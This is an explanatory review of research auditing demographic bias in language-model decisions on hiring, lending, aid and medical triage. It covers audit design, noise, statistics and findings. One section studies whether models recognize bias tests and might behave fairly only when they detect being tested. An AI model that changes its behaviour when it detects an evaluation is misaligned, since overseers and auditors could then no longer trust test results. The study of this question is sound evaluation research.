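Setting the temperature to 0 makes a model pick the most probable word every time, which should eliminate the noise. It did for three of the four models that the team ran on its own computer. A model accessed over the internet still gave different answers to the same prompt in 2.3% of comparisons, probably because of how the provider's servers group and process requests. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports inconsistency rates for models that grade other models' answers at temperature 0, ranging from 0.13% for a Claude Haiku model to between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

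An auditor therefore can't use a noise floor measured in another study, or even one measured on the same model through another provider. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, estimated a floor of about 0.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, but on a different service from the one that ran the main test. The paper acknowledges that the comparison holds only if the two services are similarly noisy.

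A flip rate that doesn't exceed the floor isn't proof of fairness, as a little algebra shows. Suppose a model approves version A of a file with probability *p* and version B with probability *p* + δ. Two runs of version A will disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is that version's noise floor. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that

expected flip rate = average of the two versions' noise floors + δ²

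If the chances of approval are 50% and 60%, the two noise floors are 50% and 48%, which average 49%, and the expected flip rate is 50%. The ten-point difference in an applicant's chances raises the flip rate by only one point, which an audit could easily miss, but it widens the net gap by the full ten points. This is why Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend using a directional test such as McNemar's to look for bias toward a group, and reporting the flip rate next to the noise floor for each type of decision.

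The formula also casts doubt on a comparison from the first section. Basu and Chakraborty found that demographic swaps flipped fewer decisions than trivial edits did, and took this as a sign that protections work. But on the same files, a swap shouldn't produce fewer flips on average than pure noise. The pairs with trivial edits may have included more close calls, or the models may have been more sensitive to a synonym than to a name. Either way, those pairs are a poor baseline for the demographic swaps.

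Estimating the effect on one applicant requires repeated runs of both versions. Bellibatlu and colleagues advise alternating the versions in random order, so that a change in the provider's service doesn't affect one more than the other. One run of each version per file is enough to estimate an average effect across many files.

### Looking in many places

Most audits test several groups, decisions and models. If an auditor makes 36 independent comparisons where no real effect exists, and counts any result with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, about two will look like real effects on average, and there is an 84% chance that at least one will.

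The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 36 tests, a result counts only if its probability under chance, called the p-value, is below 0.05/36, or about 0.0014. This makes any false alarm unlikely, but it misses many real effects.

The *Benjamini–Hochberg* procedure is less strict. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/36, the next with 0.05 × 2/36, and so on. The auditor then accepts the last finding whose p-value falls under its threshold, along with every finding before it. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted findings should be false. Kline and colleagues used a related method to identify 23 companies that discriminate against Black applicants, and they expect about one of the 23 to be a mistake.

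Neither correction helps if auditors try many analyses and report only the best one. They can guard against this by choosing the main comparison before they collect the data.

### Can the format reverse the result?

Even well-run audits of models disagree about whom the models favor. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) proposes that the form of the question explains much of the disagreement. Lukk wrote 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, modeled on GoFundMe campaigns, and used names to signal race and gender. In separate tasks, fourteen models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked several requests by priority, and divided $10,000 among the applicants.

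When the models rated one request at a time, they gave Black applicants 0.09 points more than White applicants, with smaller advantages for Hispanic and Asian applicants. When they ranked requests side by side, they placed Asian applicants 0.067 positions lower than White applicants, equivalent to dropping one place in every fifteenth list. Hispanic applicants may also have ranked slightly lower, and Black applicants ranked about the same as White applicants. A researcher using only one method would have reported either favoritism toward minorities, from the ratings, or a small penalty for some of them, from the rankings.

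In the money task, most models split the money equally when the requests were identical except for the names. Lukk then disguised the comparison by pairing the names with different stories, rotating the stories so that each group had each one equally often. Equal splits nearly disappeared in the comparisons by race, and the average gap between White and other applicants rose from $36 to $121. Lukk concludes that tests with near-identical applicants understate the disparities in realistic use.

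Some of that increase could be noise, however. Lukk averaged the sizes of the models' gaps regardless of direction, so chance differences push the average above zero even when names have no effect. Varied stories leave more room for such differences than identical ones. The gaps were also small compared with the effect of the stories themselves. Applicants whose hardship had an external cause, such as a layoff, got $469 more than those whose own choice had caused it.

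### Testing the reversal in hiring, lending and triage

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tests whether the reversal carries over to decisions that regulators watch. Its September 2026 audit sent 40,726 requests to five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two open models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5-397B. They took 12 résumés, 12 credit files and 12 emergency cases, and tested each one under 40 different names, five for each combination of two sexes and four racial groups.

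The models rated single applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applications in sets of four. The ranking sets came in four kinds:

| Applications | What differed between applicants | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | Names from different racial groups | The usual, transparent test |
| Identical | A hobby or neighborhood, within one group | Would the models treat any irrelevant detail the same way? |
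| Varying quality | Names from different racial groups | A disguised test |
| Varying quality | Names from one group, with made-up labels | A placebo, to see how often chance looks like bias |

The study's main question, chosen before data collection, was whether the treatment of Black job applicants, compared with White ones, reverses between rating and ranking. It did not reverse. The difference between the two formats was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17. Another 36 planned comparisons covered four contrasts (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against White ones, and women against men) in three domains and three formats. None was statistically significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple comparisons.

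The yes-or-no hiring decisions are the easiest to compare with employers' decisions. The models shortlisted 56% of applications overall. They shortlisted Black applicants 0.2 percentage points less often than White applicants, a difference of −0.2 with an interval from −0.5 to 0.2. The 2.1-point gap that Kline and colleagues found among large companies is far outside this range. This is good evidence about the five models, but only for 12 résumés. A name can usually change only a close decision, and the test may have included few of those.

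In the disguised rankings, being listed first improved a ranking by 0.11 positions. This *position effect* was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect in any domain. The uncertainty is too large to say that position matters more, so it's safer to conclude that it matters about as much as any demographic effect in the study. Rotating the order, as Vohra and Ravikiran did, prevents any group from benefiting from it.

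### What the null result excludes

An audit that finds nothing may have had too little data to find anything. Vohra and Ravikiran approached this problem in three ways.

They **planted disparities** by adding differences of known size to the triage rankings, then checked whether their analysis found them. The analysis estimated differences of 0.25 and 0.50 as 0.19 and 0.48, so the method works for effects of that size. It estimated differences of 0.05 and 0.10 as 0.03 and 0.08, but with intervals that included zero. The effects in dispute are about this small, so the check gives little evidence that the method can detect them. The check also tests only the statistics, not the models, because the planted differences would show up even if a model never detected that a name sounded Black.

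Vohra and Ravikiran's strongest evidence is the **equivalence test**, which reverses the usual burden of proof. The researcher names an effect large enough to matter and checks whether the data rule out anything that big. To rule it out, the 90% confidence interval must lie entirely between that effect and its negative. Vohra and Ravikiran used the effect sizes Lukk had reported, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings.

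The hiring rankings failed this test at first because the data could not rule out an effect as large as 0.174 positions. After seeing that estimate, the researchers added 3,000 ranking requests, bringing the total to 750 different sets of applicants. The largest effect the data allowed then fell to 0.052 positions, which was inside the margin. Adding data after seeing the results is less rigorous than fixing the sample in advance, but the researchers disclosed the extension and had set the margin before it.

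Finally, they ran Lukk's original aid requests on their own five models. Both effects were in the same direction as the published ones, at −0.064 positions for Asian applicants and +0.193 points for Black applicants. But the intervals were wide and included zero, so this only weakly supports the idea that something about the aid requests produces the reversal.

The null result leaves several possibilities open:

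- **A small rating advantage.** Black applicants got 0.047 points more than White ones in hiring and 0.045 more in lending. Taken alone, each interval excludes zero. A slight advantage of about half the size that Lukk found is a more natural reading than no effect.
- **Ranking penalties in lending and triage.** The smallest effects that the study could reliably detect there were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, well above the 0.067 in question.
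- **Rankings without ties.** Vohra and Ravikiran let the models give equal ranks, unlike earlier audits. They acknowledge that the reversal may depend partly on forcing a choice.
- **Effects that cancel.** The 36 comparisons are averages. A name that helped some applicants and hurt others equally could leave all of them near zero.

The result also doesn't contradict the shifts of 1.5 to 6 points that Arcuschin and colleagues found. They tested different models, and their files often stated race or religion outright, which is a stronger cue than a name.

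### Do models recognize the test?

If a model can tell that it is being tested for bias, its good behavior in the test may not carry over to real use. Lukk offers three possible explanations for the equal splits. The models may have recognized that they were being tested, they may have seen similar bias tests during training, or an equal split may be the right answer when two requests are otherwise identical.

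Vohra and Ravikiran started new sessions, showed each model requests it had answered earlier, and asked what each request was for. Given a list of options, the models identified 100% of the transparent tests as tests of fairness or bias. But they also chose that option for 70% of the disguised tests and 74% of the placebos, which contained no comparison between groups. Apparently, seeing the option in the list led the models to choose it. When the models had to describe the purpose in their own words, they mentioned fairness or bias for 89% of the transparent tests but only 2% of the disguised ones.

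The models therefore usually identify a transparent test, at least when asked about it afterward. It is less clear whether this changes their decisions. They gave equal ranks in every transparent set, but they also did so whenever otherwise identical applications differed only in a hobby or neighborhood. Equal ranks could come from an attempt to hide a racial preference, but a model making no such attempt would also give them, since the applications had the same merits and the instructions allowed ties.

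The hobby sets don't fully settle the question, because the models described 89% of them as bias tests too. Four otherwise identical applications look like a test, whatever differs between them. A transparent ranking test that permits ties therefore provides almost no information about bias. Auditors can disguise the comparison, as both studies did, or submit each application separately. When the models described single applications, they never mentioned fairness or bias.

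### When the groups get different files

Disguised tests and small side experiments carry another risk, which affected Vohra and Ravikiran's own work. They repeated part of the hiring test with reworded instructions to see whether the wording mattered. Under one rewording, applications with Black names averaged 3.01 out of 5, and those with White names averaged 3.43. A harmless change of wording seemed to have produced a large racial gap.

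The two groups had different applications. To save requests, the researchers had used only some of the combinations of résumé and name, and their schedule happened to give Black names to weaker résumés more often. With the original wording, the two groups' résumés already differed by 0.43 points. When the researchers compared equivalent applications, the effect of the wording disappeared. It stayed near zero when they repeated the experiment with each group's names appearing equally often on every résumé.

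The safest design pairs every name with every file. If that is impractical, each group should appear equally often on each file, and the auditor should check that the groups' files have the same average score before comparing names. This check is worth repeating for every subset of the data, because subsets can be unbalanced even when the experiment as a whole is balanced.

### From the test to the deployed system

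Vohra and Ravikiran used a short prompt that asked for only a number. An employer's system might include a long job description, company rules, a search tool and a second model that checks the first. A result for the model alone may not apply to that system.

Vohra and Ravikiran still found no demographic gap when the models submitted their decisions through a software function, as an automated workflow would require. Step-by-step reasoning may matter more. They had turned it off wherever possible, and when they turned it on for two models, the rating advantage for Black job applicants fell from 0.075 points to 0.009. This result is only suggestive because it covers just two models and one domain.

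Temperature can also distort the comparison. At temperature 0, the model always gives its most likely answer, so a detail that raises the chance of approval from 49% to 51% changes a no to a yes, while one that raises it from 60% to 90% doesn't change the answer. If the real system runs at a higher temperature, the second detail affects the applicant's chances much more than the first, but an audit at temperature 0 would rank the first as more important.

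The remedy is to audit the system that will make the decisions, using its own prompt, tools and settings, and files like the ones it will receive. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so an institution also needs to repeat the test, and measure the noise floor again, whenever the model may have changed.

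## What have hiring audits found?

Most of the recent hiring audits find that an applicant's name changes a model's decisions only slightly, and that the change helps women and Black applicants more often than it hurts them. Several audits of older systems found penalties for these groups instead. Each result applies to the models tested and the way they were asked, and how a model is asked can affect its decisions more than the name does.

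### Fourteen models, one applicant at a time

The closest copy of the employer experiments is the June 2026 audit by Gao and colleagues. They took about 6,000 real US ads for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of applicants for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. Each model, acting as a hiring manager, saw one applicant at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to a phone screen.

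GPT-3.5-turbo, the only 2023 model tested, favored White names by 2.12 percentage points, about the same as the gap among large US employers. Of the 13 newer models, seven clearly favored Black names, by 0.61 to 3.01 points. Two more leaned the same way, but their gaps were not statistically significant after correcting for testing 14 models. The other four showed no clear gap.

The researchers tested for gender bias by running 48,048 pairs on 13 of the models. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points. Ten of the other 12 favored women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points. The table gives some of the results, with flip rates calculated from the published counts.

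| Model | Release | Race gap (points) | Race pairs that flipped | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 for White names | 5.8% | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | No clear gap | 9.5% | 5.80 for women |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 3.01 for Black names | 15.2% | 0.84 for women |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | No clear gap | 11.7% | 0.68 for women |
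| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | No clear gap | 7.4% | No clear gap |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 1.60 for Black names | 5.9% | 0.67 for women |

GPT-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, favored neither race overall, but its decisions on the two applicants differed in nearly 12% of pairs. Only the White-named applicant got a yes in 1,382 pairs, and only the Black-named applicant did in 1,421. Some of these differences may be noise, and others may be reactions to a particular name rather than to race. Gao and colleagues don't report a noise floor or any pairs with two names of the same race, so their data can't separate these explanations.

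The audit has other limits. The models had to answer in one word, and the researchers turned off reasoning in the GPT-5 family. They tested none of the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and no models released after April 2026. The 2023 result comes from a model that approved 91% of applicants. It rejected about 10% of Black-named applicants and 8% of White-named ones, so the result is weak evidence of how it would choose if it had to reject most applicants.

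### How blunt is a yes or no?

A one-word answer may hide small effects. Roy, Majumdar and Deb examined this in November in *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), as part of an audit of whether screening systems are ready for use. They wrote a baseline résumé for each of 14 jobs in India, then made versions that lacked required qualifications or had extra desirable ones, for a total of 210 résumés. Four open models judged them: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B.

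When three required qualifications were removed from a résumé, Nemotron-3-Ultra lowered its score out of 100 for all 14 jobs but shortlisted the candidate less often for only two of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro shortlisted the candidate less often for 12 of the 14. If a model's yes-or-no answers barely change when qualifications are missing, they probably won't show a slight reaction to a name either. Finding no gap between names in yes-or-no answers is therefore weaker evidence of equal treatment than finding no gap in detailed scores.

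Roy and colleagues used those scores to test names. They compared surnames from India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which the constitution protects, with other Indian surnames, and found no significant overall difference. They also tried 400 first names associated with White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian people. Three of the four models again showed no significant differences, but Nemotron-3-Ultra showed 29. It gave the same surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. An employer who read only the overall result could pick the one model that reacts to names.

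The researchers also list striking individual cases. In one, GPT-OSS-120B scored a weakened IT résumé at 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. But they found these cases by searching the results afterward, so chance could explain them.

Order had a far clearer effect. When the models compared two résumés, all four chose the stronger one more often if it came second, by 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These two picked the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first, though the weaker one didn't necessarily win, because the models could also declare a tie. In lists of four, the best candidate was most likely to be chosen when listed last.

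### Choosing between two candidates

*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) found a strong order effect in the opposite direction. Rozado gave 22 models, including GPT-4o and several small open ones, job descriptions from 70 professions. Each came with two CVs, one under a man's name and one under a woman's. The models chose the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time, and only one of the 22 preferred the second-listed candidate.

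The models also chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and every model favored women overall. Rozado again showed each pair twice with the names swapped, so the pairs in which the woman won both times outnumbered those in which the man did by about 14% of all pairs. This gap is much larger than the gender gaps in the yes-or-no audit.

But when the same models rated the CVs one at a time from 1 to 10, the gap nearly disappeared. They rated women 0.09 standard deviations higher than men, and no single model showed a significant difference.

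Rounding can explain part of this. Suppose a model slightly favors one candidate, as if it scored her 7.04 and her rival 7.00. Rated separately, both get a 7, but if the model must choose between them, she can win every time. Rozado's CVs were closely matched, so a name could easily tip the choice. The comparison doesn't have to create a preference for a negligible one to decide who gets an interview.

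Comparing candidates can also introduce an order effect, because one candidate has to come first. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, distinguish two kinds. A model with no preference may take the first option, which is fairly harmless, or order may override a real preference. In their example, a model scores candidate A at 5 and candidate B at 5.1, but adds 0.2 to whoever comes first. At temperature 0 it always picks the first candidate, so it looks indifferent even though it prefers B.

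To separate a model's preference between two résumés from the effect of their order, researchers raised the temperature, which makes answers more random, and asked many times. With enough randomness, the preferred candidate wins more often across both orders. In one case from their tests of GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, the models' choices favored one résumé by 1.5 to 1, even though order had hidden the preference. Order can therefore make a model choose the candidate it would otherwise choose less often.

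Yin and colleagues also found that these models tended to choose the first of two strong candidates but the second of two weak ones. That may help explain why Rozado's result conflicts with the Indian audit's, but it probably isn't the whole explanation, because the models in the Indian audit favored later résumés even when all the candidates had the required qualifications. The two audits also used entirely different models, so an employer has to test which position its own model favors.

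Names can also affect a model's choice when they signal the same race and gender. Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris", both ordinary White men's names, in 82 of 128 direct comparisons.

But comparing résumés doesn't always reveal more than scoring them separately. When the rules allow ties, models often rank identical résumés equally, as the previous section described. An employer who uses a model to score every applicant and then choose among the finalists needs to test both steps.

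### How much does each line of a résumé count?

A gap of one or two points is easier to judge when compared with the effect of real qualifications. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*. They work at Malt, a freelance marketplace, and studied Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model that the company uses.

They ran a factorial experiment, which tries every combination of the chosen features. They built 10,800 profiles of software developers and matched each with 16 project descriptions, for 172,800 cases. Every name appears equally often with every level of experience, price and skill, so the difference in average scores between two names is the effect of the name. The model estimated each candidate's chance of being hired on a scale from 0 to 10. The table shows how much the score changed when a candidate differed in various ways from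 an ideal candidate (a man with a European name).

| Difference from the ideal candidate | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Too little experience | −2.25 |
| No track record on the platform | −1.2 |
| Distantly related skills | −0.7 |
| Price above or below the client's target | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Wants remote work for an on-site project | −0.5 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| Woman's name | +0.002 |
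| Arabic man's name | +0.001 |

Adding up such fixed amounts explained 90% of the variation in scores. The two name effects were indistinguishable from zero, and the model mostly used the features a recruiter would expect. The penalty for charging too little is more debatable, because in its explanations the model took a low price as a sign of inexperience even when the profile stated the person's years of experience.

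The model treated the groups slightly differently in ways the averages don't show. Too little experience lowered scores by 0.07 points less for candidates with Arabic names than for the reference group, while having no track record lowered them by 0.07 points more. When the researchers switched from developers to writers of search-optimized web content, women's names did lower the score significantly.

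They then had the model rank three candidates at a time. Names and education made up a larger share of the total weight than before, which fits Rozado's finding that comparison amplifies small preferences. But the shares of experience and reputation fell sharply, so the share for names may have risen partly just because those features counted for less.

### Specialized decision models

Some screening tools now use decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing any text. They are much cheaper and faster than ordinary language models. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) tested two decision models, JEV and Laya, alongside OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. In this November audit, the models scored 572 real CVs with a line added at the top giving a name or stating the person's gender, ethnicity or origin.

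These lines changed JEV's scores, but by no more than 0.37 points out of 100 on average. Compared with CVs with White names, it scored those with Black names 0.24 points higher and those with Asian names 0.11 points lower. The researchers could detect such small effects because JEV gives a CV almost the same score every time.

The GPT models showed no significant effect on average scores, but their results varied much more between runs than JEV's. Rerunning GPT-6 Luna on the same CVs changed about 30% of the places on a shortlist of five, compared with 18% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 3% for JEV. Adding a demographic line displaced 25–50% of the shortlisted candidates for GPT-6 Luna and 4–15% for GPT-6.1 Sol, so it often changed no more than a rerun did. Variation this large could hide a bias as small as JEV's. It is also a problem in itself, because a candidate near the cutoff can lose a place by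 chance.

A consistent model can still be of little use. Laya gave identical answers on every rerun but was barely better than chance at telling suitable candidates from unsuitable ones. The other three models weren't much better. Given one suitable and one unsuitable candidate, they would score the suitable one higher about 63–65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Why did earlier audits find penalties?

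The belief that AI screening penalizes minority applicants rests largely on audits of older systems. Roy and colleagues cite several audits from 2024 in which changing the names on résumés produced racial and gender disparities in how GPT models ranked them. They also cite a large experiment by An, Huang and colleagues, published in 2025, in which women's names raised scores and Black men's names lowered them.

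These findings are now mostly of historical interest, but not all of them conflict with the newer ones. Some of the older audits tested embedding models, which convert text to numbers so that software can find résumés resembling a job ad. Rozado notes that one such audit found a preference for White names and a disadvantage for Black men. Embedding models don't go through a chatbot's post-training, so there is little reason to expect them to behave like chatbots. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* reports that models used to retrieve résumés can react as much to edits unrelated to demographics as to changes of race or gender.

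The result for Black men could also hold even if Black applicants have a small advantage overall. Gao and colleagues report one race gap per model, combining men and women, so a larger advantage for Black women could hide a penalty for Black men.

Not every early audit found a penalty. Gao and colleagues mention a 2023 audit by Veldanda and colleagues that detected no racial or gender bias, although its résumés differed in more than names. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2024 audit by Gaebler and colleagues found no significant differences for GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.3. GPT-3.5-turbo's bias toward White names may therefore depend as much on the test as on the model's age.

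Anzenberg and colleagues hid names and other personal details on about 10,000 real applications, then compared how often each group scored at or above the median. With GPT-4o, 76.6% of Asian applicants did, compared with 68.5% of White and 65.9% of Black applicants. The model couldn't have reacted to names, so the differences came from the rest of the résumé. They could reflect real differences in qualifications or proxies such as a college or an employer. A company can therefore find that its tool selects Black applicants less often even though the tool ignores names or slightly favors names associated with Black people. The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells a competing hiring model that did better in their test.

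### Did post-training reverse the direction?

Gao and colleagues suggest that internet text taught early models to favor White applicants, that later post-training pushed models the other way, and that developers have since moved them toward neutrality. This is plausible, but their audit didn't test it. GPT-3.5-turbo had gone through post-training too, so the explanation only works if post-training later changed. The audit also included only one model from before the supposed change.

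They point out that models favoring Black names also tended to favor women, as one would expect if the same training caused both. But that pattern depends on GPT-3.5-turbo. In their published figures, the correlation between the racial and gender gaps is about 0.3 across 13 models but roughly zero without that model. The move toward neutrality is also doubtful, because it rests on GPT-5.4-mini, while GLM-5.1, the newest model tested, had the second-largest preference for Black names.

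The best evidence comes from comparing models before and after post-training. Wang, Shen and Thaler made this comparison for ten matched pairs in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, a May 2026 study of 29 models. They stated each candidate's race, sex and disability outright. Before post-training, the models favored women and Black candidates by about 2–3%. Afterward, these advantages were roughly five times as large, and the penalty for disabled candidates was about two and a half times as large.

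Much of the growth in the race and gender effects after post-training may mean only that the models had started doing the task. Before post-training, they hardly responded to anything in the profiles, including qualifications. Afterward, qualifications counted 3.4 to 4.5 times as much as before. Relative to qualifications, the effects of race and gender grew modestly, while the disability penalty shrank.

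A study that used names instead of stated attributes gives the reversal idea a little more support. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten model families in September and found small shifts toward Black and female names after post-training. Some of the models had disfavored Black names beforehand. The larger shift was against older applicants, whom the finished models were 3.6% less likely to choose. In the Olmo family, whose developer publishes the intermediate versions, this age bias appeared when the model learned from example answers, the same stage that most improved its use of qualifications.

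Post-training also made the models' decisions more similar. The share of applicants they consistently rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%, and ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across combinations of race, sex and age. Much of this similarity probably reflects similar assessments of who is qualified, but it leaves rejected applicants with fewer chances elsewhere.

These experiments show that post-training can change how much group membership affects a model's judgments. They don't show why GPT-3.5-turbo differs from its successors, because neither study compared it with its own earlier version. Newer training text could also explain the difference. To test whether post-training is responsible, a developer could train two copies of the same model, leave the material about fairness out of one copy's post-training, and give both the same résumés.

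## What have audits of medical triage and advice found?

Audits of medical advice have mostly found larger effects than the recent hiring audits, especially on referrals for mental health assessment. They usually state the patient's group outright instead of signaling it through a name, and most of the models they cover are old or small. The results are also harder to interpret, because too much care can harm a patient as well as too little, whereas nearly every job applicant wants to be selected.

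### A thousand emergency cases

The best-known audit appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. Mount Sinai, the New York medical school that led the work, described it in an announcement, *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). The researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases. They repeated each case with 32 different patient backgrounds, keeping the clinical details identical, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations.

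The models were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further testing for low-income ones. A review, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026), reports that these patterns appeared in all nine models and remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

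The most quoted figure is that models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times more often. The review says the comparison is with "other groups", but Mad in America's *AI Medical Advice Biased Against Marginalized People* quotes the researchers as writing "than clinically indicated". The quotation is probably more accurate, in which case the figure compares the models' recommendations with what doctors thought the patients needed, rather than with the models' advice for other patients.

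An earlier version of the study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), tested GPT-4o and eight open models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Phi families on 500 invented cases. It measured how far each model's average recommendation for each group differed from its recommendation when no group was mentioned, ignoring the direction. On a scale of 0 to 100%, the differences averaged only 0.7–2.3% for urgency and 0.3–1.2% for testing. For mental health assessments, they ranged from 2.2% for Gemma 2 9B to 25.0% for Qwen 2 72B, with GPT-4o at 22.2%.

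The team didn't measure how much the answers varied between runs, so the smallest of these differences may be partly noise. The mental health results are too large to be explained by noise. Two physicians reviewed cases in which at least five of the nine models had added an assessment, and found no clinical reason for it.

One of those cases was a 45-year-old who had hurt their lower back lifting a heavy box. The models added a mental health assessment when the patient was gay, bisexual or transgender, but also when they were heterosexual. Heterosexual patients appear in four of the five examples the researchers list. A note about back pain wouldn't normally mention sexuality, so the models may have taken any mention of it as a hint that the problem was psychological. This can't be the whole explanation, because across all cases they recommended assessments more often for LGBTQIA+ patients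 than for heterosexual ones.

The researchers then challenged GPT-4o on 40 of its mental health recommendations. The model had cited the patient's group as a reason for 30 of them, and it withdrew 20 of those. It withdrew 4 of the other 10. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, a summary of the published paper, reports a 67% success rate for prompting, which matches the 20 out of 30. A hospital is unlikely to get the same benefit, because its staff would have to know which recommendations to challenge.

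A later study, *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025), found a weaker form of the same tendency in digestive medicine. In June 2025, ten models answered questions about 100 invented clinic patients. The odds of a mental health referral were 1.49 times as high for low-income patients as for patients with no stated background, and 1.63 times as high for Black homeless patients. At those odds, a model that referred 20% of the patients with no stated background would refer about 29% of the Black homeless patients. The two research teams overlap, so this isn't a fully independent confirmation.

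Advice on psychiatric treatment can also change with the patient's race. *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (Bouguettaya, Stuart and Aboujaoude, 2025) compared answers from Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and a medical version of Llama 3. In one example reported by TechTarget, ChatGPT and the medical model recommended medication for a patient with ADHD but left it out when the prompt stated the patient's race. The comparison was qualitative, so it's better evidence that such changes happen than of how often they do.

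### Do doctors change their answers too?

If a rewritten case is ambiguous, a doctor might also respond to it differently. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, tested this in September by giving the same cases to models and physicians. They started with 1,954 cases, which included health questions from Reddit, messages from invented cancer patients, and exam questions. GPT-4o then rewrote them in up to four ways:

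- **Gender swap.** A male patient becomes female, or the reverse.
- **Gender removal.** "A 66-year-old male" becomes "a 66-year-old patient".
- **Colorful tone.** The patient sounds slightly more emphatic, usually through an added "really" or "very".
- **Uncertain tone.** The patient hedges with words such as "maybe" or "I think".

Only the Reddit posts and the cancer patients' messages got the two changes of tone. Including the originals, there were 6,232 scenarios, each with three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether the patient should come in, and whether the patient needs a test, a referral or some other medical resource.

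Ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience made 7,356 annotations on 2,454 of the scenarios. Three physicians read each scenario, and none saw two versions of the same case. The majority answer on the original version counted as correct. The five models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 32B, DeepSeek-R1 32B and MedGemma 27B, Google's medical model. All five were well behind the leading models by the time the study appeared.

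On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the majority 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than the individual physicians did (90.5%). Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and rewriting the cases often raised that rate further. When the cases were rewritten in a colorful tone, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points and Qwen2.5's by 15.9.

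The physicians were also affected. Their accuracy on the same two sources was about five points lower with a colorful tone than on the originals. This probably overstates their sensitivity, because each physician's own vote helped decide which answer counted as correct for an original case. Other physicians had already decided the answer for the rewritten cases, so ordinary disagreement between doctors would lower the score even if the tone had no effect.

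### The cases where physicians held firm

A rewrite might also have accidentally changed the medical content, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority answer was the same before and after the rewrite. This excluded between 9% and 27% of cases, depending on the question and the type of rewrite. The last column of the table averages over the three questions and four rewrites.

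| | Accuracy on all original cases | Change after rewriting, where the physician majority held |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | +0.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −3.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.7% | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 89.9% | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 78.1% | −14.2 |
| MedGemma 27B | 74.2% | −1.3 |

The physicians appear stable partly because the researchers kept only cases on which the physicians had been stable. A fairer comparison would use one panel of physicians to choose the cases and a second to measure how much physicians change their answers. The models' losses are still informative, because the models changed their answers on cases where most doctors saw no reason to.

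It is less clear what the models were reacting to. When the researchers swapped the patient's gender, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy in judging whether the patient should come in fell from 83.9% to 60.8%. When they removed the gender, it fell from 84.2% to 60.5%. The similar drops suggest that the model may have reacted to something else about the rewritten text. The researchers could have checked this by having GPT-4o reword the text without changing the patient's gender, but the benchmark doesn't include such a rewrite.

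The results also don't show a general bias against women. Most differences in accuracy between male and female patients were not statistically significant. An exception was MedGemma, which was 8.5 points less accurate on cases about women when judging whether the patient should come in. It was still 5.5 points less accurate on those cases when the patients were changed to men. The gap seems to come more from the medical problems in those cases than from the patient's stated gender.

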